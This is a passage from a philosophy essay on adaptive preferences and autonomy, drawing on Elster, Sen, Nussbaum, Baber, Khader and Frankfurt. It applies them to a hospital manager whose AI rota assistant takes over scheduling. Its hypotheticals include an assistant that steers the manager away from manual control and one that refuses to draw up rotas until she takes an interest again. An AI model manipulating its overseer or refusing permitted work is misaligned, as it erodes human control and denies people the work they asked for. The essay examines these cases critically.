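Freedom to do otherwise is one sign that a preference has not adapted. If someone wants to do something and knows she is free to do it or not, then necessity can't have shaped what she wants. The manager in version 2 meets this condition, because she could have kept drawing up rotas by hand. Unfortunately, so does the manager in version 4, where the manual system was always available and the assistant only made it sound tiresome. Elster concedes that other "disreputable psychic mechanisms" may still be at work.

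It also matters that she knows she is free. Elster suggests that in societies with little social mobility, people expect none and fit their wants to that expectation. Similarly, a manual override that nobody has used for a year might be too little known to stop the system's users from adapting their wants.

He also looks at whether a person's wants go beyond her options. Someone who wants many things she can't have is evidently not in the habit of adapting. He becomes suspicious when a person thinks the best option available to her is also the best there could be. He recognises that this is weak evidence, because character planning could produce the same match. Luck could produce it too. And a manager who wants a bigger budget than she can have may still have adapted her preferences about rotas.

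Another test is to give the option back. If the manager's wish to draw up rotas returned with it, that would suggest she had adapted, since learning doesn't usually reverse just because the old situation returns. Elster cautions that some changes, such as addiction, persist without being learning, and that some learned preferences do reverse. The test also has problems in the rota example. If the manager is badly out of practice, she may not want the task back even though she originally adapted. In version 3, she might have given up rotas because they had become impossible, and it would be reasonable for her to want them again once they were possible.

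His last sign, which he suggests "quite tentatively", concerns rankings. Let S₁ and S₂ be two sets of available options, and write x P₁ y if a person strictly prefers x to y when her options are S₁. Her preferences meet the condition for autonomy if there are no x and y for which

x P₁ y and y P₂ x

A strict preference may fade into indifference, because there is no need for fine distinctions between things that are out of reach. Indifference may also sharpen into a preference, but a strict preference must not reverse. If the fox used to prefer raspberries to strawberries, he shouldn't start preferring strawberries when he gives up on the grapes. Elster also gives the example of a free civilian who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard there. Once inside, he prefers being a guard even to being free, and ranks being a prisoner last.

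The manager's case could follow the same pattern. Suppose she used to like drawing up rotas best, editing the assistant's drafts second, and leaving everything to the assistant least. Once she can no longer draw up rotas, she likes leaving everything to the assistant best and editing drafts least. Both of those options were available throughout, so an auditor could have asked her about them before and after. Elster would see no reason for the loss of one option to reverse her ranking of the other two. But perhaps she enjoyed editing drafts only while drawing up her own rotas kept her familiar with the wards, and editing became a chore without that knowledge.

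In the table below, the manager is indifferent in versions 1, 3 and 4, and in version 2 she actively prefers the assistant.

| Version | Kind of change | Can she still draw up rotas by hand? | Would she want to, if she could? | Has a strict preference reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unnoticed adjustment | adaptation | no | probably | no |
| 2, learning | learning | yes | no | yes |
| 3, deliberate resignation | character planning | no | perhaps | no |
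| 4, steering | manipulation | yes | no | no |

The signs hardly separate version 1 from version 3. They do separate version 2 from version 4, but the wrong way round, because the only manager whose strict preference has reversed is the one who learned something. But Elster meant the ranking condition to help tell adaptation from character planning when there is no direct evidence of how a preference formed, and he had already set learning aside. Version 1 would fail the condition if the manager went past indifference and came to despise manual rotas, as Elster expects people who adapt to do. She says only that she doesn't care, though, which the condition allows.

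### What adaptation harms

Adaptation doesn't reduce a person's power. Elster notes that if someone can bring about what she wants, how she came to want it makes no difference to her power. The manager can still stop the assistant whenever she likes, so Carey and Everitt's shutdown conditions do not detect the change in what she wants.

Her welfare may even improve, since she is no longer frustrated. Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. Suppose, with invented figures, that people in 1750 would have rated village life at 10, industrial life at 6 and a more prosperous industrial life at 7. By 1850 industry has raised people's ambitions, and they rate the same three at 3, 8 and 12. They have industrial life, want the more prosperous version, and would hate to go back to the village. A utilitarian who uses only rankings can't say whether the change was good, because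 people ranked village life first in 1750 and last in 1850. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to call the change a mistake, because satisfaction fell from 10 to 8.

Elster finds that verdict unacceptable. He thinks that people who start to want more than they have can become more autonomous as well as more frustrated, and that a large gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a small loss of satisfaction. Otherwise tranquillisers would be a good remedy for social problems. But he admits a gap in his argument. If people were frustrated because they had unrealistic hopes of getting rich, a utilitarian could discount that frustration as a product of false beliefs, and might then judge the change worthwhile.

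The hospital could face a small version of this choice. If it let the manager draw up the rotas for two of her ten wards, she might again want to do it for all ten, and be less happy than when she didn't want to do it for any.

A person whose preferences depend on her current situation can also end up worse off through a series of changes she approves of. Elster borrows an example from the economist von Weizsäcker, in which someone obsessed with novelty welcomes any swap that gives her more of whichever good she has less of. She starts with ½ of one good and 1½ of another, swaps these for ¾ and ½, and then for ¼ and ¾, which leaves her with half as much of each good as she started with. Elster compares adaptation to the opposite temperament, that of a person who refuses any swap that reduces what she has most of. Offered the same swaps in reverse, this person would refuse them and keep the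 smaller amounts. An overseer with that temperament would never tell an assistant to undo the losses.

It is less clear that adaptation is irrational. Elster calls some complete reversals of preference "blatantly irrational", but losing interest in the impossible can prevent much unhappiness. *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), a critical discussion of his account, denies that adaptation conflicts with rationality or autonomy.

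His claim about autonomy needs more support. He thinks adapted preferences are not autonomous because they come from a causal process that the person doesn't control. But people acquire a taste for coffee or for a local accent in much the same way, and few would call that a loss of autonomy. In a later repair of his argument, adapted preferences are not autonomous because the process is covert, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference.

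### Is adaptation a red herring?

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argued in 2017 that adaptive preferences are a "red herring". Some of them are troubling, but in his view not because they are adaptive. Others are clearly harmless, as when a teenager who is never going to play professional football gradually loses interest and takes up something else.

We can test this on the rota example by keeping everything in version 1 except the change in the manager's preference. The hospital makes manual rotas impossible, but she still wants to draw them up. She has lost the same option. If the task gave her influence over her wards, or kept up a skill she was proud of, she has lost that too. Her staff are just as exposed to the assistant's mistakes, and she is now also unhappy about the loss. All these harms come from removing the option, and adapting would have spared her only the unhappiness, so Dorsey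 seems to be right on this point.

Version 4 also supports his view. The manual system is still there, so the manager isn't adapting to the loss of an option, yet most people would find this case more disturbing than version 1.

The problem with version 1 might still be how the manager's preference changed. The managers in versions 1 and 3 could have lost the same option, have the same attitude to it and be equally happy. If version 1 is worse, it must be because the manager in that version had no say in what happened to her preference. But the teenager had no say in what happened to hers either. Unless something else distinguishes the manager from the teenager, version 1 doesn't show that an obedient system can reduce autonomy, and neither Elster's contrasts nor his signs provide that distinction.

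Even so, an overseer who has adapted will not ask for the lost option back, and Dorsey's argument does not change that. The manager is now much less likely to regain the work, which is a loss to her if it was worth having but not if it was only ever a chore.

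## Desires formed in deprivation: surveys, testimony and content tests

The manager in version 1 used to have the work she no longer wants, but many people have never had the things they don't ask for. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argue that people who live for years with hunger, overwork or abuse often come to want very little, and tell interviewers they are managing well enough. Elster's contrasts depend on how a preference formed, which is often hard to discover. Sen and Nussbaum instead start from what a person lacks, and ask whether her contentment is any reason to leave her without it.

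### Contentment as a measure of well-being

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, argues that deprived people may be used to inequality, see no prospect of change and regard the existing order as legitimate. It is then sensible for them to enjoy small mercies and want only what seems feasible, since this saves them much disappointment. But anyone who measures their well-being by their happiness, or by how many of their desires are satisfied, will conclude that they are doing fine. Sen holds that an underfed and overworked person is badly deprived whatever these measures show.

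Some writers claimed that a typical rural Indian woman would find a question about her personal welfare unintelligible, or would answer it by describing how her family was doing, and inferred that the idea of personal welfare doesn't apply in such a society. Sen thinks this inference is wrong. Women's views of their own interests can change quickly when they take paid work or become involved in politics. In the meantime, a woman who thinks only of her family's welfare is less likely to object when she gets less food and medical care than the men, and undernourishment is bad for her whether or not she has an opinion about it.

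Sen therefore prefers to look at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished, reading and writing, and appearing in public without shame. Researchers can measure many of these without asking people whether they are satisfied. In the 1980s there were about 93 women for every 100 men in India and 102 in Africa. Women tend to outlive men when both get similar food and care, so Sen took the Indian figure as a sign of neglect. At the African ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women, and a satisfaction survey could not have detected their absence because it only reaches people who are alive.

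Low expectations can also leave people worse off. Sen treats the division of work and goods in a household as a kind of bargaining, in which a person who puts less value on her own well-being tends to get a worse deal. He cites a study of lacemakers in Narsapur, India, who made goods for the world market. They thought of lacemaking as a spare-time activity, so they could not bargain for a fair wage.

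### What widows said about their health

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, describe it as the country's first public health survey. Sen later compared the answers of widows and widowers. Nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about 2.5% of the widows did. Bengali widows generally had harder lives than widowers, so Sen doubted that they were so much healthier. He thought they had quietly accepted their condition.

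The gap is enormous, but it has several possible explanations. The widows might have had a lower standard for good health. They might have known they were ill and seen no point in telling an official, or thought that a widow shouldn't complain. Srinivasan and colleagues note that Indian health surveys often let one member of a household answer for another. If that happened in Singur, the figure would partly reflect what a widow's relatives had noticed. Only the first explanation involves a change in how the widows saw themselves. None is directly about what they wanted, since a woman could call her health fair and still have wished for a doctor.

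In 2002 Sen made a similar argument about whole Indian states. Kerala had the country's highest literacy and longest lives, but also by far its highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, where schools and clinics were poor, had one of the lowest. For the same illnesses, people in the United States reported even higher rates than people in Kerala. Sen concluded that people with better education and medical care are better at recognising when they are ill.

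Studies that compare individuals fit this less well. Srinivasan and colleagues describe an analysis of Indian surveys conducted between 1995 and 2004, in which people with no education were about two and a half times as likely as the most educated to say they had been ill in the previous 15 days. In their own analysis of 2014 data, people of lower social and economic status also reported more illness. However, *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* (2023) cites Indian surveys in which wealthier people reported more illness, even though poorer people die younger.

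Neither pattern shows whether poor people under-report. Suppose 60 out of 100 poor villagers are ill and half of them know it, while 20 out of 100 rich villagers are ill and all of them know it. The poor villagers will report 30 illnesses and the rich villagers 20, even though the poor villagers leave half of their illnesses unreported.

Measuring how much illness people fail to report requires examining the same people who answered the survey. In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) compared people's reports with diagnostic tests and found that the reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease. This supports Sen's distrust of self-reports, but it is weaker evidence of adaptation, because high blood pressure usually has no symptoms and someone who has never had it measured may not know they have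 it.

Other researchers defend self-reports because people act on them. *In general, how do you feel today?* (2014) explains that how people perceive their health largely determines whether they seek care, so the perception is worth measuring for its own sake. Sen also accepts that for a headache or nausea, feeling ill is part of being ill.

If a hospital surveyed its managers about the rota assistant, some answers would be better evidence than others. If a manager says she finds rotas dull, that is about as good evidence as the hospital could get. If she says that she could still draw one up, or that the assistant's rotas are fair, her answer is more like a guess. The hospital would do better to test her skill by giving her a blank month to fill in, and to check the rotas' fairness by counting the nurses' weekend shifts.

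### Nussbaum's cases and Baber's reply

Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* describes several women she met in India. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. She eventually left him and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln, where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. She did not protest, and Nussbaum thinks she did not see this as a wrong done to her.

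Nussbaum also talked to severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable clean water. They had known nothing else and apparently felt no anger about it. After a government programme to make them more aware of their situation, they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. When asked what had changed most, they answered almost in chorus that they were cleaner now.

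Nussbaum takes these as cases in which habit, fear and low expectations had distorted what people wanted. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, thinks they show something much more ordinary. People often have to choose the least bad of several bad options, and they would take a better one if they could get it. On her account, Vasanti's preferences were, from best to worst:

1. a home and no beatings;
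2. a home and occasional beatings;
3. no home and no beatings.

She believed that the first was impossible, so she chose the second. She left once she knew that her parents' family would take her back, which they did, against custom. The change was in her information about her options. Jayamma would similarly have preferred a better job, but she had good reason to think she wouldn't get one and saw no sense in being upset as well as underpaid.

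Baber gets this result by distinguishing preferences from desires. A desire, in the sense she thinks Nussbaum has in mind, is something one feels, such as a craving. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another after due thought and with all the relevant information. A person can be wrong about her preferences or unaware of them. For example, a student may take Spanish when she would have chosen Sanskrit had she heard of it. So the villagers could have preferred clean water all along without craving it, and getting it would have made them better off even before they began to ask for it.

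For contrast, Baber describes the 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, in which hostages became attached to the robbers. One hostage begged the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers, and later said that all her values had changed. She didn't want to escape when she was offered the chance. The women Nussbaum describes did take opportunities when they came, and Baber infers that their preferences had not changed. Baber thinks real adaptation happens, but rarely.

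Elster would draw the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour, since he treats a wish that returns when the option does as a sign of adaptation. Baber says the fox preferred grapes the whole time and had deceived himself about it. Much of this disagreement is about the word "preference", since both accept that the fox stopped longing for grapes and that he would eat them if he could. But Baber doesn't need to claim that anything was wrong with the fox's mind, or with Jayamma's. They need a better option, and perhaps someone to tell them about it.

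Baber's definition makes it hard to find evidence against her, though. If information leads someone to choose differently, Baber can say the new choice is what they had preferred all along. She cites surveys about wife-beating. In Rwanda, 96% of women said it could be justified. In Nigeria the figure fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013, and in Benin from 39% to 10% over a similar period. Baber suggests many of the women were describing the local rules, and answered differently once they learned that other people lived by other rules. That may be right, but the figures would have fallen just as fast if the women had changed their minds about what was acceptable. Nussbaum's evidence isn't decisive either. She relied on conversations with a few people, and had to reconstruct the Andhra Pradesh women's earlier state of mind after the programme had changed it.

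Most people outside philosophy seem to be closer to Baber. In *Adaptive Preferences*, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked lay people about a story in which a woman endures domestic violence. They often thought her attitude was adaptive, but also tended to see it as rational, free and an expression of who she was. Their answers varied with their gender and politics, but not with the culture in which the story was set. They also showed some tendency to blame the woman. These answers don't show that she is autonomous, since lay people may be wrong. The blame is also a reason to be careful with their verdict, because people who think she chose freely may find it easier to hold her responsible for what happens to her.

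On Baber's view, the manager in version 1 probably hasn't changed her preference. If the hospital restored manual rotas, she would probably go back to them, so she is worse off without them even though she has stopped wanting them. Version 4 looks more like Stockholm, because the manual system is still available and she doesn't use it. But a preference in Baber's sense has to be informed. If the manager would go back to her spreadsheet after hearing a fair account of what she had given up, then she still prefers it, and the assistant has only hidden this from her.

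### Disabled people who say their lives are good

People without disabilities usually expect disability to be much worse than disabled people say it is. In a 1999 study, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with serious and persistent disabilities, and 54% described their quality of life as good or excellent. In an American study from 1994, researchers asked emergency medicine staff to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, whereas 92% of people with such an injury said they were.

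The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes accepts that adaptive preferences exist, but objects to dismissing these answers as adaptation on the grounds that people who can't walk have good reason to persuade themselves that walking is overrated. Calling a disabled person's satisfaction adaptive, in the sense that discredits it, assumes that disability is bad for her. Her testimony is about whether it is bad for her, so the argument is circular. It would also discredit too much. If a gay man in a town that despises gay people says he is glad to be gay, his neighbours could explain his contentment in the same way.

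Barnes also thinks that ignoring what disabled people say about their own lives is an injustice to them. They know what their lives are like, and those who became disabled as adults have lived both with and without a disability. They also do not sound resigned, since many campaign angrily against inaccessible buildings and discrimination at work while saying they do not want to be cured.

The surveys show that confident outsiders can be badly wrong about life with a disability, but they don't prove that disability is harmless. Nearly half of Albrecht and Devlieger's interviewees did not call their quality of life good or excellent, and those who did may have meant that it was good considering their circumstances. People who died of their injuries could not take part.

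Barnes's objection does not defeat the Andhra Pradesh case, because malnutrition and dirty water make people ill whatever they think of them. We can tell that the villagers lacked something important without first deciding that their contentment was misguided. The same standard should apply to the manager. Her indifference to rotas is not evidence that she lost anything by giving them up, and anyone who thinks she did needs a separate reason to believe the task was good for her.

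### Tests of what a person prefers

The philosopher Thomas Hill invented the Deferential Wife, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses among its hard cases. She wears what her husband likes, invites his friends and moves to a new city for his career. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She seems perfectly happy, so asking whether she stands by her preferences would reveal no problem. Many philosophers still doubt that she governs her own life. Some conclude that to judge whether someone is autonomous, one has to look at what she wants or at the society she lives in.

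Nussbaum's test is a list of ten capabilities that any decent society should secure for everyone. They include a life of normal length, bodily health, bodily integrity, play, practical reason (forming and reflecting on a plan of life) and some control over one's surroundings. Under the test, people choosing basic political principles give less weight to a preference to go without one of these. Nussbaum offers the list as a foundation for such principles, not as a definition of autonomy, so a person could fall below the list's minimum and still make her own decisions. Baber objects that the list helps little when its items conflict, as when a poor farmer can live in harmony with nature only by letting wild animals eat his crops.

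Natalie Stoljar's test is about autonomy. Her 2000 paper discusses women who risked unwanted pregnancy by not using contraception. Some had weighed the pros and cons quite carefully, but counted among the cons that contraception would mark them as women who planned to have sex. Stoljar argues that such a choice is not autonomous, however carefully made, because it depends on an oppressive norm that the woman has absorbed. Weaker tests of this kind don't rule out any particular choice, but require a person to respect herself or have a sense of her own worth.

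Other tests look at a person's social position. Marina Oshana requires that a person have a wide range of options and be able to pursue goals that differ from those of whoever dominates them. In later work, Stoljar requires that a person be able to break oppressive norms without ending up worse off. Maud Gauthier-Chung goes furthest. *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (Khader 2020) reports her view that the autonomy that matters in practice consists entirely in equal access to opportunities for well-being. On views like these, two people with the same thoughts and feelings can differ in autonomy because one lives in a fairer society.

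Serene Khader rejects that approach. In a 2011 book on adaptive preferences, she proposed that a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing (a minimally good human life), if it formed under conditions that did not favour flourishing, and if we have reason to think the person would change it under better conditions and after thinking about it critically. A woman who eats last and least in a poor household might be an example, if she would eat properly once there was enough food and nobody expected her to go without. Khader does not say that this woman lacks autonomy. She treats the preference as a reason to talk to the woman about what would help, and the woman's agreement is still needed.

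### The charge of paternalism

Nussbaum knows that content tests invite the charge of paternalism, or overriding people's wishes for their own good. Critics ask what right feminists have to tell real women what to want. She answers partly that her list concerns what people are *able* to do. A society must make sure that everyone can eat, but someone who has food may choose to fast. She adds that deferring to existing wishes isn't neutral either, since tradition and intimidation can weaken people's desire for freedom itself.

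She also notes that the women in Andhra Pradesh were pleased with the changes and would not have chosen to go back. This is encouraging, but approval after a change can't settle the matter alone, because people may adapt to an improvement just as they adapt to deprivation. Elster's villagers of 1850 didn't want to go back either. The Andhra Pradesh women's approval is more convincing because they had lived in both conditions and could name what had improved.

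Khader worries about the consequences of using the word "autonomy" in politics. Feminists disagree about who is autonomous under oppression, so she doesn't think intuitions can settle which account of autonomy is right. She asks instead how well each account serves feminist purposes, which include limiting paternalism. We usually defer to people's decisions about their own lives because the decisions are theirs. If an account makes decent social conditions part of autonomy, oppressed people lack autonomy by definition, and we lose the usual reason for deferring to them.

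She gives three reasons why this is dangerous:

- It can deepen oppression. Restricting beauty practices might reduce sexism, but would take away one way for disabled women to resist being treated as invisible or sexless. It might also reinforce the view that women can't make decisions for themselves.
- It can leave people worse off. Some women in a community that Uma Narayan describes wear veils partly because their income depends on a shrine, and the shrine attracts visitors partly because of the women's visible purity. Closing it would cost them their living.
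- It discards information. People who live under an unjust system often know better than reformers what a reform will do to them, and their resistance may be a sign that the reform is a bad one.

Khader's essay *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* gives the example of a teenage girl who leaves school to marry the man her parents have chosen. There are no decent jobs for girls who finish school, and marriage offers some security. If policymakers decide that she isn't autonomous, they have little reason to ask why she is leaving. If they think autonomy consists in having good opportunities, they may believe that forbidding the marriage makes her freer. But she might then have neither a husband nor a job. Khader also wants to end early marriage, and thinks the way to do it is to give girls an alternative that they themselves recognise as better.

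She also objects to tests like Stoljar's because it is hard to tell whether someone has absorbed an oppressive norm or is merely complying with it. A girl who thinks that marriage is her best route to security may be right. And if absorbing a norm destroys autonomy, it is odd to single her out, since boys absorb norms too, such as the norm that they should earn money.

A defender of social tests could reply that lacking options is different from lacking judgement. To say that the girl's circumstances deprive her of autonomy is to criticise the circumstances, and the remedy is to change them, not to overrule her. Khader considers this distinction but doubts it would help much in practice, because people are used to thinking of autonomy as an inner ability. Her argument is therefore mainly about the consequences of using these definitions. It gives a charity or a government good reason to avoid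 them, but it doesn't show that oppression leaves people's autonomy intact.

Critics have accused views like Khader's of quietism. They argue that if oppressed people's wishes deserve deference, and oppression teaches them to accept their situation, then nobody may ever change anything. Khader answers that one can condemn an injustice without claiming that its victims can't think for themselves. Low wages at the brick kiln are unfair however Jayamma feels about them.

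An AI system could be paternalistic in this way. Suppose the rota assistant had a built-in content test that classified the manager's indifference as an unfortunate adaptation. If it then refused to draw up rotas until she took an interest again, it would no longer be obedient, and she would have lost control of the decision as well as the work. Nussbaum's distinction between being able to do something and having to do it suggests a milder approach. The hospital could keep the manual system working, make sure managers know about it, and leave them free to ignore it.

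### What is the manager deprived of?

The manager passes Nussbaum's test in all four versions of the example, because she has a salary, a profession and a home, and nobody needs to draw up rotas to live decently. Some versions of Nussbaum's list include being able to use practical reason at work, so a manager whose assistant took over every decision might eventually have a complaint, but losing one task falls far short of that. None of the four preferences is inappropriately adaptive by Khader's 2011 test, since not wanting to draw up rotas is consistent with flourishing.

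The manager would also pass Stoljar's earlier test, unless she had absorbed an oppressive norm. The norm that sensible managers leave scheduling to the software may be silly, but it doesn't oppress anyone. The weaker tests are more promising for version 4. If a year of steering had convinced the manager that her judgement about her staff was worthless, she would have something in common with the Deferential Wife. But the assistant in the example only made manual control sound tiresome, and she could find it tiresome and still think highly of herself.

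Tests of social position come closest to distinguishing the versions, but they do so on the wrong basis. A strict test that required the manager to have the option of manual rotas would count equally against versions 1 and 3, even though she thought the matter through in version 3. It would not count against the steering in version 4, because she still has the option there.

So content tests don't support the claim that the manager has lost autonomy. They were meant for people who lack food, safety or equal standing, and they set a minimum that a well-paid professional easily meets. An AI system could bring someone below that minimum while obeying her, which would be much more serious than a change of attitude to rotas. For example, she might ask it to fill every evening and, as a result, stop caring about her friends or her sleep.

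One could set a different minimum for an overseer, such as the fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues require. A preference that put the manager off checking the rotas would then be a problem however she came by it, even if she had simply found them dull, as in version 2. It would mainly harm the nurses. But this minimum tests whether she is fit to oversee the assistant, which is separate from whether she is autonomous, since someone can autonomously decide to neglect her job.

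Parts of Sen's argument also apply to the manager. Her silence doesn't prove that the arrangement suits her, just as the lack of protest at the kiln didn't prove that the wages were fair. His point about bargaining applies too, because if she puts little value on her say over the rotas, she is unlikely to insist on keeping it when the hospital next reorganises. By then she may also be too out of practice to threaten to do the work herself.

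The largest difference is that she remembers the alternative. She used to draw up rotas and cared about doing it, so in this respect she is more like someone who became disabled as an adult than like the women of Andhra Pradesh, who had known no other way to live. This gives her testimony some weight and lets others compare what she wants now with what she wanted before.

Her successor may not be able to make that comparison. Suppose a new manager arrives after ten years, and nobody in the hospital has drawn up a rota by hand for most of that time. If asked whether she minds, she will say no, and she will have no earlier wish to compare that answer with. Like Baber's student who has never heard of Sanskrit, she might still find that she enjoyed the work if she tried it for a month. But she could only try it if somebody had kept the old system running.

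## Tests that ask whether a person stands by the preference

Endorsement tests leave the manager to judge whether she stands by her new attitude and, unlike content tests, set no minimum for her to meet. This avoids paternalism, but it works only if whatever changed her attitude did not also impair her judgement.

### Wanting to want something

Most endorsement tests descend from Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He contrasts first-order desires, such as wanting to take a drug, with second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, like those behind character planning. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand them better, without wanting to take the drug. Frankfurt is more interested in what he calls a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to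 act.

Frankfurt imagines three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The first hates his craving and wants not to act on it, so he takes the drug against his will. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. The third is delighted to be addicted, and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thinks this willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he would have taken it whether or not he wanted to act on the craving.

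The manager has lost a desire, so the question is whether she wants to be someone who doesn't care about drawing up rotas. In version 3 she clearly does, because she decided to become that person. In versions 1 and 4 she may never have thought about it, which would make her a wanton about rotas, as most people are about what they eat for breakfast. If someone asked her, she would presumably say she was happy as she is, and she would then pass in all four versions. A manager would fail the test if she left everything to the assistant each month but wished she still cared.

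Gerald Dworkin developed a similar account in the 1970s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought autonomy includes the ability to ask whether one identifies with a desire or would rather override it. So a manager who has never examined her attitude can still be autonomous, provided she is able to examine it. Dworkin added a condition about how the desire arose, which makes his full account partly a historical test.

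Both philosophers wanted to explain which decisions deserve protection from well-meaning interference. If a smoker who is trying to quit has asked his friends to hide his cigarettes, they have some excuse for ignoring him when he demands one, but they would have no such excuse if he were content to smoke.

### The regress

Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) points out that a second-order volition is only another desire. Suppose the manager is torn between drawing up a rota and leaving it to the assistant, and she wants her desire to delegate to win. Why should this extra desire settle which of the other two is really hers? She might not care whether it prevails, and then she would be a wanton one level up. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, that desire needs backing too, and so on without end. Otherwise, something other than its level must give it authority.

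Frankfurt had foreseen the problem and thought a person could end the series by committing herself decisively. For example, if she wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on her work, she can reply that there is no point in asking whether she wants to want to want it. Watson found this arbitrary, and added that if the commitment is what matters, the levels of desire are unnecessary.

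Watson instead distinguishes wanting from valuing. People making a decision usually ask which action is worth doing rather than which desire they would like to act on. A person's values are the principles and aims that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make up a good and defensible life. She is unfree when something other than her values moves her to act. For instance, a man brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it when he no longer sees any reason to stay married.

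Watson noticed that some desires influence a person's values for as long as they last. The person can recognise this afterwards, because she judged differently before the desire and does so again once it has gone. This helps with a passing craving but less with a steady influence. If the manager uses the assistant every month, she may never be free of its influence long enough to compare her judgements.

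In a later essay, Frankfurt defined a decisive commitment as a wholehearted one, which a person makes without reservation and sees no reason to reconsider. Ending her reflection there need not be arbitrary. A person who has added up a bill twice and got the same total may be wrong, but she has a reason to stop adding. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* makes a similar point about someone who judges that further reflection would only confirm her decision.

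Critics reply that some people have good reason to be divided. Edwina Barvosa-Carter argues that people of mixed race often inherit conflicting values and traditions, and can't avoid ambivalence in many of their decisions. It would be strange to call them less autonomous for noticing the conflict. Thorough manipulation would also produce wholeheartedness. In version 4, the manager would have doubts and fail the test if the assistant's steering only half worked, but she would pass if it worked completely.

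Other philosophers avoid the regress by giving up the hierarchy. Marilyn Friedman proposed that desires of every order should be integrated with one another, with none having priority, and Laura Ekstrom developed an account based on coherence. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if it fits with the rest of what she wants and believes. This test could expose a change that affected only part of her outlook. If the manager still wants influence over her wards and still thinks she should know her nurses' circumstances, her indifference to rotas looks out of place. But a change that reached those values as well would restore the fit. The test can also count against desires that come from learning. A man who grew up thinking that dancing was sinful, and then discovers that he loves it, has a new desire that clashes with most of what he believes.

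### Approval that someone else produced

Suppose a hypnotist makes a man want to give away his money, and also makes him want to have that desire. The man then passes Frankfurt's test. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls accounts like Frankfurt's "structural". They have trouble here because the hypnotised man's desires can have exactly the same structure as those of someone who thought the matter through.

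Frankfurt accepted this consequence. He wrote that someone else can be responsible for a person's having a free will. If another person deliberately caused a willing addict's addiction, he thought, both may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. He compared them to two people who, unaware of each other, flick switches for the same light at the same moment. Each is fully responsible for the light going on, though neither is solely responsible.

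He may be right about responsibility, but a person can be responsible for acting on a desire and still have a complaint against whoever planted it. In version 4, the manager is responsible for unfair rotas that she didn't bother to check, but this doesn't excuse the developers who trained the assistant on her approval.

The same difficulty arises without a hypnotist. Elster thought people adapt their preferences because wanting the impossible is frustrating. Wishing one still wanted it is frustrating too, so the pressure that removed the manager's interest in version 1 could also remove any wish to have that interest back. An endorsement shaped by the same pressure as the preference is not an independent check on it.

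### Full information and clear thinking

Another approach is to ask what the person would want if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well. In Richard Brandt's version, a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the facts. This test would identify any desire that depends on a mistake, even one the person endorses wholeheartedly.

In *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005), Anita Superson argues that such tests fail to rule out the desires that trouble feminists most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* (2009) describes deformed desires as those that people form in response to unjust social conditions and do not benefit from satisfying. The Deferential Wife's desire to put her husband first is one example. She could know that he gains from the arrangement, that other women live differently and that her upbringing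 taught her to defer. She could reason correctly about all this and still have the desire. Information removes a desire only if the desire depended on ignorance, and hers may depend on how little she thinks she matters.

Superson therefore adds a condition, taken from Kant, that a deformed desire is irrational for someone who appreciates her own equal worth. This would exclude the wife's deference, but it adds a moral claim about persons, which brings the test close to a content test. *Dupes of Patriarchy* objects to Superson on grounds of evidence. It distinguishes six ways a woman's choice can be related to deformed desires, and someone who sees only the choice may be unable to tell which applies.

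Full information is also hard to imagine coherently. The real manager could learn a lot from drawing up rotas, but a manager who knew everything would already know every nurse's circumstances, so she would learn nothing from the task and might not want to do it. Peter Railton's version avoids this difficulty by asking what the fully informed person would want her actual, less informed self to want. But it still relies on the judgement of someone whose knowledge would make her very unlike the manager.

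### Adaptive preferences a person approves of

Some philosophers use endorsement to defend adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what is possible. People do this continually, and it would be hard to plan a life otherwise. Someone who can't get into medical school may come to want a career in nursing, and he has reason to pursue that career even though his lack of options shaped the preference. On this defence, a preference normally gives a person some reason to act on it, and so does an adaptive preference if the person would endorse it on reflection, while the adaptive preferences he would disown are irrational.

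Defenders of these tests admit they lack a precise account of reflection. If any reflection is enough, a man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea could think over these preferences, approve of them and pass the test. If reflection requires full information, almost nobody can do it. The defenders also face the objection that someone who sets very low goals to avoid disappointment is wasting her life, however happily she endorses them. They resist this conclusion because it would make what she ought to want depend on her talents.

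Whether the manager stands by her preference depends largely on what she considers. If she considers only whether it is sensible not to want manual rotas, she will probably say yes in every version. If she also considers why she stopped wanting them, she might disown her attitude in version 1 or 4. She might also reasonably keep it, just as a man who took up running to impress a colleague can admit why he started and still love running.

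### Being glad afterwards

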